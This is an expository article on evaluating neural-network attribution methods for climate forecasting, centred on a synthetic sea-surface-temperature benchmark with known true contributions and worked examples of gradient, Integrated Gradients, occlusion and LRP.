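# Benchmarking neural attribution methods on synthetic geoscience data with known ground truth

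## Why explanations of climate networks need a known answer

An attribution method explains a neural network's prediction by giving each input a number for its share of that prediction. Climate scientists turned to these methods because neural networks often forecast well but store what they have learned in thousands or millions of numerical weights, and reading the weights reveals almost nothing about the climate. When the input is a map, the attributions also form a map, which a scientist can compare with what oceanographers and meteorologists already know. On real climate data, however, nobody has the correct attribution map. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, proposed using artificial climate data that follow a known formula, simple enough that each input's true contribution can be calculated. Researchers can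 then score attribution methods against these true contributions.

A forecasting problem from 2019 illustrates what the methods are for. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2019) describes a network trained to predict whether temperatures at a point on the west coast of North America would be above or below normal about two months ahead. The input was a map of sea surface temperature anomalies, which are departures from normal, calculated by subtracting the 1980–2009 mean at each place and then removing the long-term linear trend. The map was divided into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, and each cell's anomaly was one input to the network. Training adjusted the network's weights to match its answers as closely as possible to the recorded temperatures in roughly 18,000 samples from 1950 to 2000. The trained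 network got the sign right 67% of the time.

That is better than chance, so some part of the ocean must have carried useful information. To find out which part, the three researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules that pass a prediction back through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. Averaged over the correct forecasts of warm conditions, the LRP maps highlighted the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific. Earlier studies had tied both regions to temperatures on that coast, and Toms and colleagues took the match as a good sign. They had deliberately picked well-studied climate patterns to see whether the methods would recover familiar science before anyone used them to look for something new. That is a sensible place to start, but a scientist hoping to discover an unfamiliar source of predictability has no earlier literature to check the map against.

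Explanations of this kind are *post hoc*, because the scientist applies the explanation method after training the network and doesn't change its weights. A linear regression doesn't need this extra step because its coefficients can be read directly. The explanations are also *local*, because each one concerns a single prediction. In a companion task, Toms and colleagues had a network distinguish El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from its cold counterpart, La Niña. The LRP map highlighted the eastern Pacific for a 1998 El Niño and the central Pacific for a 1987 event, matching the location of the warming in each case. A *global* explanation would describe the network's behaviour over all predictions at once and would blur that difference.

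### Sensitivity and attribution

The question "Which region mattered for this forecast?" can mean which region the forecast is most sensitive to or which region contributed most to it. Suppose a network takes two grid cells as inputs and computes y = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂. If x₁ = 0.1 °C and x₂ = 2 °C today, the forecast is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 °C. Another degree of warming in cell 1 would raise the forecast by 3 °C, compared with 0.5 °C for cell 2, so the forecast is six times as sensitive to cell 1. But cell 2 contributed 1.0 °C of the 1.3 °C forecast.

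The numbers 3 and 0.5 are *sensitivities*, which measure how much the prediction changes for a small change in one input. The gradient is the list of sensitivities for all the inputs. It is the same everywhere in a linear formula, but in a neural network it usually differs from one input map to the next. The numbers 0.3 and 1.0 are *attributions*, the shares of the prediction credited to each input. Attributions here are in degrees of forecast, while sensitivities are in degrees of forecast per degree of ocean.

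An attribution also needs a baseline, the reference input against which it explains the prediction. The attribution divides up the difference f(x) − f(x̄), where x is the actual input and x̄ is the baseline (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*). In the two-cell example, the baseline is a map of zero anomalies, for which the forecast is zero, so the two attributions add up to the whole forecast. A different baseline would give different attributions for the same forecast.

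Sensitivity and attribution can disagree completely when a function is nonlinear. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use the function sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point where both inputs are zero. The output there is 0 + 1 = 1. The sensitivities are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, while the contributions are 0 from X₁ and 1 from X₂. (The example implicitly assumes a baseline at which both terms vanish, such as X₁ = 0 and X₂ = π/2. With (0, 0) as the baseline, there would be nothing to attribute.) They consider sensitivity and attribution equally valuable, which seems right, but it is a mistake to read one as the other. Someone who mistook a gradient map of the two-cell forecast for a map of contributions would study the wrong patch of ocean.

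### Maps that look right

The most common way to check an explanation is to see whether the regions it highlights make physical sense. If they do, the scientist trusts the explanation and probably the network as well.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how badly attribution methods can fail on networks that classify images. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, which destroys what the network has learned. Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, produced practically the same maps however many layers they randomized. Two methods that climate scientists use widely did somewhat better. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input. With both, the positive and negative signs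 in the map became disordered almost at once, but a bird in the input photograph was still recognizable in the map after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

In another experiment, they shuffled the labels on the training images so that the labels no longer reliably matched the images. The networks memorised the shuffled labels and did no better than guessing on new images, but the explanation maps still traced the shapes of the handwritten digits. Even an edge detector, a simple image filter with no trained network, produced pictures much like those of some explanation methods.

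Input×Gradient and related methods multiply the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input carries over into the attribution map. This could easily happen with ocean data too. During a strong El Niño, the largest anomalies lie in the tropical Pacific, so multiplying the anomalies by more or less arbitrary gradients will tend to highlight that region and produce a map that a climate scientist would find very convincing.

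The opposite error is just as possible. A network may forecast well by exploiting an accidental pattern in the data, and an accurate explanation of that network will look physically implausible. Anyone who judges explanations by plausibility will then reject the explanation instead of questioning the network.

Scientists also differ on what counts as plausible, and they have many explanation methods to choose from. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained a network to identify the decade of annual temperature maps, then explained its prediction for the simulated year 2068 with two standard methods. In some areas, the two methods gave contributions of opposite sign. Physical intuition might help a scientist decide between them, but the scientist might equally find a plausible reason for either explanation.

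The randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues do not rely on anyone's intuition, and they are good at exposing methods whose maps do not depend on what the network has learned. Passing them is weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still attribute the prediction to the wrong cells.

### Tests that delete inputs

The other usual check is to delete the inputs that an attribution map marks as important and see how the prediction changes. Bommer and colleagues ranked all grid cells by their attribution, highest first. They altered the top 1% of cells in the input map, fed it to the network and noted whether the network still predicted the same decade. They repeated this with the top 2%, the top 3% and so on up to 50%, and averaged the results over many input maps. If the highest-ranked cells are the ones the network relies on, the predictions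 should start to change after only a small share of cells is altered. Researchers treat this as a test of *faithfulness*, meaning how well an attribution map reflects what the trained network computes.

A deletion test can rank attribution methods, but it cannot show that the top-ranked method is right. Suppose deleting the cells chosen by method A lowers a network's accuracy from 90% to 70%, and deleting those chosen by method B lowers it to 60%. Method B ranks higher, but deleting some other set of cells, which neither method found, might have lowered accuracy to 20%. Mamalakis and colleagues make this objection in their benchmark paper, and testing every possible set to rule out a better one is impractical. Even on their coarse maps of 458 cells, there are more than 10⁶⁰ ways to choose a tenth of the cells.

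The version of the ranking above also scores a map only on the order of its cells. A map that assigns two cells 1.0 °C and 0.3 °C gets the same score as one that assigns them 0.31 °C and 0.30 °C, although a scientist would draw rather different conclusions from the two.

Deleting scattered cells in the middle of an El Niño by setting them to zero anomaly produces an ocean that has never existed. This is an *off-manifold input*, an artificial input unlike anything in the data, and the network's output may change because the map is strange rather than because the deleted cells were important. Higgs and colleagues add that physical balances tie climate variables together, so altering one alone generally breaks physical consistency. They suggest altering coherent groups of variables instead.

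Evidence from image networks suggests that this problem occurs in practice. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing tests of this type often struggle to separate established attribution methods from randomly generated maps. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculate such scores inconsistently, which affects the results, and that the rankings can be untrustworthy. However, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), itself critical of these tests, cites object-recognition work in which several methods did beat a random map.

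*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) raises a more basic difficulty. A deletion test defines importance by a procedure, and the paper argues that such a procedure is itself an explanation method. The attribution method Occlusion-1, for example, sets one input to zero and records the change in the prediction. Scoring an attribution map by deletion therefore comes close to checking whether two explanation methods agree when neither is known to be correct.

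### Building the answer in advance

The benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues starts from the answer instead. It has four steps.

1. Generate synthetic inputs: a large number of random maps that statistically resemble real sea surface temperature anomalies.
2. Choose a known function F that turns each map into one number, standing in for a regional climate variable. Their F is additive, a sum of separate functions, one for each grid cell, so that each cell's true contribution is just the value of its own function (with zero anomalies as the baseline).
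3. Train a network on the pairs of maps and numbers, without giving it F.
4. Apply the attribution methods to the trained network and compare their maps with the true contributions.

When the correct answer is known, a comparison can show that every method fails, including the best one. It also covers the sign and relative size of each cell's contribution, which a ranking of cells leaves out, and nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks reasonable.

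The scheme depends on step 3 because the methods explain the network, while the ground truth comes from F. The comparison is fair only if the two are nearly the same function. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore generated a million synthetic maps, compared with about 1,650 in the monthly observational record from 1880 to 2017 that Toms and colleagues used for their El Niño task. With this much data, the network reproduced slightly more than 99% of the variance of F on maps not used in training.

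Bommer and colleagues doubt ground truths for neural networks in general. They regard them as approximations that are not guaranteed to match the features a network uses, and they point out that methods built on different mathematical ideas would need different ground truths. Mamalakis and colleagues concede part of this, saying that some discrepancy will always remain between a network and the function it is trained to approximate. How much the objection matters depends on which of three questions a benchmark score is used to answer.

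Users of attribution methods most want to know whether the map is faithful to the network, but the benchmark tests this only indirectly. Suppose that the two cells in the formula 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ are neighbours whose anomalies are always equal. A network that had learned 1.75x₁ + 1.75x₂ would make exactly the same predictions as the formula. When both anomalies are 1 °C, a perfectly faithful map of that network assigns 1.75 °C to each cell, but the answer key assigns 3 °C and 0.5 °C, so the benchmark gives the attribution method a lower score for describing the network correctly. Anomalies in real neighbouring cells are only roughly equal, but sea surface temperature varies smoothly enough for this to be a concern.

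The two neighbouring cells show why high accuracy on new data, the usual evidence that a network matches the known function, cannot establish that it does. Higgs and colleagues similarly found that, in a small chaotic system, a very accurate network could depart furthest from the governing equations where it forecast best.

The known function used by Mamalakis and colleagues is additive, so one patch of ocean cannot change the effect of another. They acknowledge that it may not represent more complex physical problems. If the real climate depends heavily on interactions between regions, a method could score well on the benchmark and still give misleading explanations of observations.

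Outside a benchmark, the true function is unknown, so researchers must ask whether the attribution map matches the network and whether the network matches nature. Higgs and colleagues describe two recent cases in which researchers could partly check the match with nature by comparing the gradients of machine-learning weather models with those of conventional physics-based models. For the storm Xynthia, Baño-Medina and co-workers (2025) found that both kinds of model traced the storm's strengthening to the same narrow filament of moisture. Tian and co-workers (2026) found that the gradients of GraphCast, a machine-learning model of global weather, overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten, even though they were numerically exact and so described GraphCast's own sensitivities correctly.

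## Building a synthetic climate dataset with known contributions

The benchmark's imaginary forecasting problem resembles the one Toms and colleagues worked on. The output represents something like a region's temperature or rainfall some months later. Mamalakis and colleagues had to invent both the input maps and the formula that turns them into the output. They wanted maps realistic enough for the results to matter to climate scientists. The formula had to be complicated enough to need a neural network, but simple enough that anyone could work out what each patch of ocean contributed.

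### A million random oceans

A 10° by 10° grid divides the globe into 648 cells, and the 458 ocean cells serve as inputs. Each synthetic map is a list of 458 numbers. Mamalakis and colleagues drew a million such lists, equivalent to about 83,000 years of monthly data, from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero, MVN(0, Σ). The values in each cell follow a bell curve, and the matrix Σ sets how strongly each of the 104,653 pairs of cells varies together. They set Σ equal to the correlations in COBE-SST 2, a Japanese record of observed monthly sea surface temperatures.

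Suppose the observed correlation between two neighbouring cells is 0.8. To reproduce this correlation in the synthetic maps, a computer draws two independent numbers z₁ and z₂ from the standard bell curve, then sets x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂. The two cells have the same spread, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and their values usually have the same sign. The procedure for 458 cells is the same, except that each cell mixes up to 458 independent numbers.

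Without the correlations, each map would look like random noise. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, describe such inputs as nonspatial data arbitrarily arranged on a grid. The correlations give the maps patches of warm and cold water, and teleconnections, which are links between distant regions. The patches are rather crude, with abrupt jumps between neighbouring patches that Krell and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid.

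The maps simplify the real ocean in other ways too. Because Σ holds correlations rather than covariances, every cell has a standard deviation of 1. An anomaly of 1 means one standard deviation, not 1 °C, and the eastern tropical Pacific, which is highly variable in reality, varies no more than any other region. The distribution is also symmetric, so each synthetic El Niño is exactly as likely as a La Niña with the opposite anomalies, whereas the strongest real El Niños are larger than the strongest La Niñas. The maps are also independent in time, although real anomalies often last for months.

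In all of these cases, the simplification leaves the true contributions unchanged, since these depend only on the formula and the map in question. Mamalakis and colleagues call the choice of distribution arbitrary and ask only that it be a reasonable stand-in for the real variable.

### The known function

The formula had to meet two requirements: the true contributions must be derivable, and the output must be nonlinear, as in most geoscience problems. The simplest form that meets both is an additive function:

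F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each Cᵢ is a *local function*, which depends on the anomaly in cell i and nothing else.

Mamalakis and colleagues used *piecewise linear* local functions, which consist of straight segments joined at break points. With enough break points, such a function can follow any continuous curve as closely as needed. Straight lines would have made F a linear regression, which can be learned without a neural network. Sines or squares would have made F nonlinear but limited the benchmark to one kind of curve.

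The idea of building F from piecewise linear functions came from the ReLU, a standard component of neural networks that returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. The ReLU is itself piecewise linear, with a single break point, so a network of ReLUs can in principle reproduce F exactly, which it could not do with a sine. This helps the network match F closely, but it also makes the learning problem probably easier than those in nature.

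Each local function has five break points, which divide it into six segments, each with its own slope. One break point is always at zero. Mamalakis and colleagues placed the others at randomly chosen quantiles of the cell's synthetic anomalies. The 0.9 quantile, for example, puts a break point at about 1.28, because 90% of the anomalies lie below that value. This keeps the bends within the range of the data. A bend at an anomaly of 6 would have almost no effect, because anomalies that large almost never occur.

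The slopes come from the same distribution as the ocean maps, MVN(0, Σ). There are six draws, one for each segment, and each draw gives one slope for each of the 458 cells. Neighbouring cells therefore get similar slopes, as one would expect if neighbouring patches of water have similar effects on a distant region. For the warmest segment, the slopes are positive in most of the northern Pacific and the Indian Ocean and negative in the eastern tropical Pacific.

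The six draws are independent, however, so the slope in a given cell can change from strongly positive to strongly negative at a break point. Occasionally all six slopes are similar and the local function is nearly a straight line. Simulations by Mamalakis and colleagues confirmed that this becomes rarer as the number of break points grows. F as a whole is far from linear, because a linear regression reproduced only 65% of its variance. The synthetic output contains no noise, so the changes in slope must account for nearly all of the remaining variance.

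Every local function also satisfies Cᵢ(0) = 0, so when the ocean is at its long-term average, F(0) = 0 and the regional climate is at its average too.

The break point at zero allows El Niño and La Niña to have asymmetric effects. With a straight line through zero, a warm anomaly and an equally large cold anomaly would have exactly opposite effects. In the real climate, the effects of El Niño on rainfall and water supply outside the tropics are not the mirror image of La Niña's. With separate slopes on either side of zero, a cell can respond strongly to cold water and weakly to warm water, or even push the output in the same direction for both. The slopes are random, so F has asymmetries of this general kind but not the ones climatologists have measured.

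Mamalakis and colleagues also averaged the maps that produced extreme outputs. The average map for the highest 10% of outputs resembled La Niña and the one for the lowest 10% resembled El Niño, which they regard as further evidence that the dataset is realistic. This evidence seems weaker than they suggest. El Niño is such an extensive pattern in the observed correlations that many smooth random functions would probably have extremes tied to it, and another draw of the slopes could easily have linked El Niño to the highest outputs instead.

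### Why the contributions are known

For an additive function, the difference between the outputs for the actual map x and the baseline x̄ is

F(x) − F(x̄) = [C₁(x₁) − C₁(x̄₁)] + … + [C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈) − C₄₅₈(x̄₄₅₈)]

Each bracket involves only one cell, so no contribution has to be divided between cells. With a baseline of zero anomalies, Cᵢ(x̄ᵢ) = Cᵢ(0) = 0, so the true contribution of cell i is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

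Changing cell i from zero to xᵢ while holding the other 457 cells fixed at any values gives the same answer, because the output always changes by Cᵢ(xᵢ). For a piecewise linear function, Cᵢ(xᵢ) is the sum of each segment's slope times the change in the cell's value within that segment, going from zero to xᵢ.

In a three-cell example, cell A has a slope of 2 between 0 and 0.5 and a slope of 4 above 0.5. Cell B has a slope of −1 everywhere, and cell C has a slope of −3 below zero. The map is x = (1, 2, −1), so cell C's slope above zero doesn't matter.

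| Cell | Anomaly | Calculation | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −1 × 2 | −2 |
| C | −1 | −3 × (−1) | 3 |
| Output | | 3 − 2 + 3 | 4 |

Cell A contributes 3 rather than 4 because the slope of 4 applies only to the second half of its anomaly. Cell C has a negative slope but a positive contribution because its water is colder than normal, and cold water there raises the output.

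If we start from the zero map and switch the cells on one at a time in the order A, B, C, the output goes from 0 to 3, then 1, then 4. The order C, B, A gives the same sequence. Each cell changes the output by the same amount in all six possible orders.

### What an additive function leaves out

Suppose instead that a region gets extra rain only when a large enough area of ocean is warm. With two cells, the extra rain could be max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). If both anomalies are 1, the output is 1, but if either cell returns to normal, the output falls to 0.

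If two cells produce an output of 1 only when both are on, removing either one reduces the output to 0. This suggests that each contributes 1, for a total of 2, even though the output is only 1. Switching the cells on one at a time gives 0 to the first and 1 to the second, whichever comes first. Giving each cell half seems fair, but that is a convention, and attribution methods follow different conventions when inputs interact.

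An additive function cannot represent this rainfall rule, because its slope with respect to one cell never depends on the anomaly in any other cell. Krell and colleagues call the lack of dependency between cells the design's major drawback. They correctly add that giving neighbouring cells similar local functions can introduce spatial relationships, but this doesn't create interactions. Even if two neighbours have identical local functions, warming one doesn't change the effect of the other. Correlations between the inputs don't create interactions either, because they affect which maps are likely to occur but don't change F's output for a given map.

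Because the slopes are random, practically every ocean cell has some influence on the output, whereas a real seasonal forecast may depend on only a few regions. The dataset as it stands therefore can't show whether a method correctly assigns zero contribution to an irrelevant cell that is correlated with a relevant one.

Making F additive removes any argument about the right answer. When inputs interact, reasonable conventions for assigning contributions can disagree, so a method may miss the reference contributions because it follows a different convention. With an additive function these conventions agree, so the error must come from the method or from the network's imperfect copy of F. There is little reason to trust a method on harder cases if it does badly on this easy one. A good score is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the method behaves when inputs interact. In the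 published version of their paper, Mamalakis and colleagues warn that the methods that did best on their data might not be equally effective in problems with interactions, or with other network architectures.

### Other ways to obtain a ground truth

Making F additive does not close the gap between F and the trained network. One way to avoid the gap is to set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units*, building small networks that each compute a chosen formula exactly. They do so because many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. In their view, true contributions derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only for a network that is guaranteed to follow the intended formula.

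Each hand-built network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test checks one part of a program. The simplest computes a weighted sum. In another, a categorical input cancels the effect of a numerical one. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug.

In the tests that include interactions, the ground truth depends on a convention. In one test, a category c, equal to 0 or 1, selects the weight for a number x. If the weights are 1 and 3, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues define the true contributions by setting x to zero first and c second, which gives 6 to x and nothing to c, even though c tripled the output. The opposite order, which they use in their cancellation test, would give 2 to x and 4 to c. A method that averages over both orders would give 4 to x and 2 to c, which would count as wrong on the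 benchmark.

Hand-built networks can also differ from trained ones. On the cancellation test, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 for the hand-built network and 0.060 for trained networks, although the trained networks matched the formula less closely. Lee and colleagues suggest that the hand-built design drives many gradients to zero, while training spreads the same behaviour over more neurons. They acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not carry over to real applications.

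Another remedy is to train the network as usual and measure the ground truth on the network itself. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the data from those that influence the model's prediction, and aim to identify the latter. They change part of the input and record how much the network's output changes. This works even if the network has learned the wrong relationship or predicts poorly.

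For images, the intervention removes a whole part, such as the wings, from a drawing of a bird. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered picture is not off-manifold. For tables of numbers, the inputs lie between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention lowers one input by one step.

A change that small measures sensitivity rather than attribution. For the three-cell function at x = (1, 2, −1), lowering each anomaly by 0.01 would give "contributions" of 0.04, −0.01 and −0.03. These are the local slopes 4, −1 and −3 multiplied by the step, and cell C has the wrong sign. This helps explain why the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to this ground truth, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues measured their network's sensitivity, so their ranking for tabular data is not a good basis for choosing a method to find how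 much each input contributed to a prediction.

The additive dataset is more practical for climate maps than either alternative because it has 458 inputs with the correlations of a real ocean. The numerical tests in *XAI-Units* use ten or twenty inputs, and the tabular test of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues uses three. With the additive dataset, however, the network can still differ from F.

### Using and altering the dataset

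The data are public as Colorado State University's *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*, under a licence (CC-BY-4.0) that lets anyone reuse and alter them with credit. Colorado State University has hosted them since June 2024 on Source Cooperative, a data-sharing site. The NetCDF file, a standard format for gridded climate data, contains four arrays:

- `SSTrand`, the million input maps, with dimensions 18 × 36 × 1,000,000
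- `y`, the million outputs of F
- `Cnt`, the true contribution of every cell to every output, for a baseline of zero, with the same dimensions as `SSTrand`
- `W`, the six slopes of each local function, with dimensions 18 × 36 × 6

A user trains any model to predict `y` from `SSTrand`, applies an attribution method to the model and compares the resulting maps with `Cnt`. For each map, the values of `Cnt` over the ocean cells should add up to `y`, which is a quick way to check that the arrays are aligned. Comparing results with the original paper requires the same data split, with the last 100,000 maps kept for testing.

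The documentation lists no array of break points, but a user can recover them by plotting `Cnt` against `SSTrand` for each cell. Each plot shows that cell's local function, and with a million points the bends are easy to locate. This helps anyone who wants a different baseline, since the true contribution then becomes Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x̄ᵢ).

Additivity makes several other changes possible without generating new data. Summing the contributions in a block of neighbouring cells gives the block's true contribution, which allows tests on superpixels. Summing `Cnt` over the Pacific alone gives a new output whose true contributions are zero everywhere else, and training a network on it would test whether attribution methods wrongly assign contributions to the Atlantic. Adding random noise to `y` would make the task more like a real forecast without changing the true contributions of F.

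Changing the maps or the local functions requires running the generating code, which Mamalakis and colleagues have also published. Replacing Σ with σ²I, a matrix with the same variance for every cell and no correlations, removes the spatial dependence. Krell and colleagues instead strengthened the correlations by blending the observed matrix with a matrix of ones. Their scripts and configuration files are in the code release *ekrell/geoscience-attribution-benchmarks*. They regridded the ocean themselves and got 460 cells instead of 458, so their maps do not match the original dataset cell by cell.

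Anyone who substitutes other local functions should check their value at zero. Mamalakis and colleagues mention sin(βx + β₀) as a possible choice, but this is not zero at x = 0 unless β₀ is a multiple of π. Otherwise, the true contribution for a zero baseline is sin(βx + β₀) − sin(β₀) rather than the function's value.

Synthetic data of this kind have uses beyond attribution. According to the data release *synthetic climate data used for Controlled Abstention Network (CAN) development* (2021), Elizabeth Barnes and Randal Barnes used data from the same project to develop networks that can abstain from making a prediction. The aim was to identify when a forecast is likely to be skilful.

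## How each attribution method computes its map

The three-cell function from the previous section is simple enough that each attribution method can be applied to it by hand. Its output at x = (1, 2, −1) is 4, and with a zero baseline the true contributions are (3, −2, 3). Suppose a network has learned this function perfectly, so any error in the map comes from the method. In the formulas below, f is the trained network, xᵢ is the anomaly in cell i, and Rᵢ is the number the method assigns to that cell.

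### The gradient and Smooth Gradient

The gradient, also known as saliency, is the simplest map:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

A computer runs the network forward on the input map, then works backward from the output, multiplying slopes layer by layer. One backward pass gives the slopes for all cells, and every software package for training networks can do this. For the three-cell function, the gradient is (4, −1, −3).

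These numbers are sensitivities, so they hold only for small changes. Lowering cell A's anomaly to 0 lowers the output by 3, not 4. Some versions of saliency also take the absolute value of each slope. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that such a map cannot distinguish inputs that raise the output from inputs that lower it.

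Smooth Gradient averages the gradient over m noisy copies of the input map:

Rᵢ = (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + eₖ

Each eₖ is a map of random noise, and the method requires m forward and backward passes instead of one. It assumes that the average slope in a neighbourhood of the map is more informative than the slope at the map itself. The user chooses the size of the neighbourhood. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the noise from a standard normal distribution, which makes it as large as their synthetic anomalies. About 31% of the noisy values for cell A then fall below its break point at 0.5. If the slope of 2 continued below zero, the smoothed gradient, which is still a sensitivity, would be about 3.4 instead of 4.

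### Input×Gradient

Multiplying each slope by the anomaly gives an attribution in units of the output:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This takes one extra multiplication per cell. For the three-cell function, the map is (4, −2, 3). Cells B and C are right, but cell A gets 4 instead of 3, so the attributions add up to 5 rather than the output of 4.

The error comes from applying the slope at today's anomaly to the whole distance back to zero. Higgs and colleagues describe the method as a first-order Taylor approximation, f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is exact if the network is linear between zero and the input.

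The approximation can fail completely where the response levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Input×Gradient assigns nothing to x, although x is the only input and the output has risen by 1. If the effect of a warm patch on rainfall levelled off like this, the strongest events would get the smallest attributions.

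### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope between the baseline x̄ and the input:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

The user chooses a baseline, and the computer moves from it to the input along a straight line, changing all the cells together. It takes the gradient at regular steps, averages it for each cell and multiplies the average by the cell's total change. As cell A goes from 0 to 1, its slope is 2 for half the distance and 4 for the other half, so the average is 3 and the map is the correct (3, −2, 3). In the levelling-off example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so x correctly gets 0.5 × 2 = 1.

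The exact attributions add up to f(x) − f(x̄), a property called *completeness*. In practice the computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, so the sum is only approximately right. With five steps, cell A's slopes are 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4, which average 3.2, and the attributions add up to 4.2 instead of 4. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring it within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. With a single step and a zero baseline, the formula is the same as Input×Gradient.

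Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input. Higgs and colleagues warn that this path can pass through states with no physical meaning, even if both ends are realistic. This seems less of a problem for anomaly maps with a zero baseline, because the intermediate maps show the same pattern at 10%, 20% or 50% of its strength, and a weak El Niño, for example, is still a realistic ocean state.

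### Occlusion of one cell

Occlusion-1 sets one cell to zero, leaves the others alone and records how much the output falls:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0)

Setting either cell A or cell C to zero lowers the output from 4 to 1, so each gets an attribution of 3. Setting B to zero raises the output from 4 to 6, so B gets −2. The method is exact for any additive function with a zero baseline, and it needs no gradients.

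The method needs one run of the network per cell, plus one for the unaltered map. That makes 459 runs for the benchmark's 458 ocean cells, and a grid ten times finer in each direction would need about a hundred times as many. Ancona and colleagues cite a related method that could take hours for a single image.

They also show that occlusion equals xᵢ times the average gradient as cell i alone moves from zero to its value, while every other cell stays at today's anomaly. This assumes that each cell's effect in isolation is what matters, and that the network's output is still meaningful when one cell is set to zero. Integrated Gradients, by contrast, moves all the cells together. Occluding larger blocks gives different results. In an image example from Ancona and colleagues, the attribution map focused on the main subject only when the blocks were large.

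### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the prediction and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that, until it reaches the input cells. Each neuron j computes a weighted sum zⱼ of the activations below it plus a constant, its *bias* bⱼ. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to neuron j, then neuron i supplies zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The *z rule* divides a neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to these amounts:

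Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls this the simple rule, or LRP-0, and most other LRP rules are variations on it. LRP-0 requires one forward and one backward pass.

Near x = (1, 2, −1), a small ReLU network can compute the three-cell function as

2·ReLU(A) + 2·ReLU(A − 0.5) − ReLU(B) + 3·ReLU(−C)

The network's four hidden neurons contribute 2, 1, −2 and 3 to the output, for a total of 4, and these contributions are their relevances. The first neuron passes its 2 to cell A, the third passes −2 to B and the fourth passes 3 to C. The second neuron has a weighted sum of 0.5, made up of 1 from cell A and −0.5 from the bias. Its relevance of 1 is split in proportion to these two parts, so cell A gets (1/0.5) × 1 = 2 and the bias gets −1. Cell A's total is therefore 4, and the map is (4, −2, 3), the same as for Input×Gradient. The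 cells add up to 5 instead of 4 because the map leaves out the bias's −1.

#### Why the z rule gives the same map as Input×Gradient

The match holds for every ReLU network because every neuron's relevance equals its activation times its gradient, Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) derived the match in *Not Just a Black Box* by cancelling terms between layers, and Ancona and colleagues proved it as part of a more general result.

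1. At the output, the relevance is the prediction itself and the gradient is 1, so the statement is true there.
2. Suppose it is true for one layer. If a ReLU neuron j in that layer is active, its activation equals its weighted sum, aⱼ = zⱼ. Then Rⱼ/zⱼ = ∂f/∂aⱼ.
3. Putting this into the z rule gives Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ for the layer below, where the sum runs over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂aᵢ, so the statement is true for this layer too.
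4. An inactive neuron has zero activation and zero slope, so it adds nothing on either side.
5. Repeating the step down to the input cells gives Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by comparing how the methods divide the joint effects of inputs.

A climate study that explains a ReLU network with both methods therefore computes the same map twice, so agreement between the maps is no evidence that either is right. If both methods do well on a benchmark, that likewise counts as a single success.

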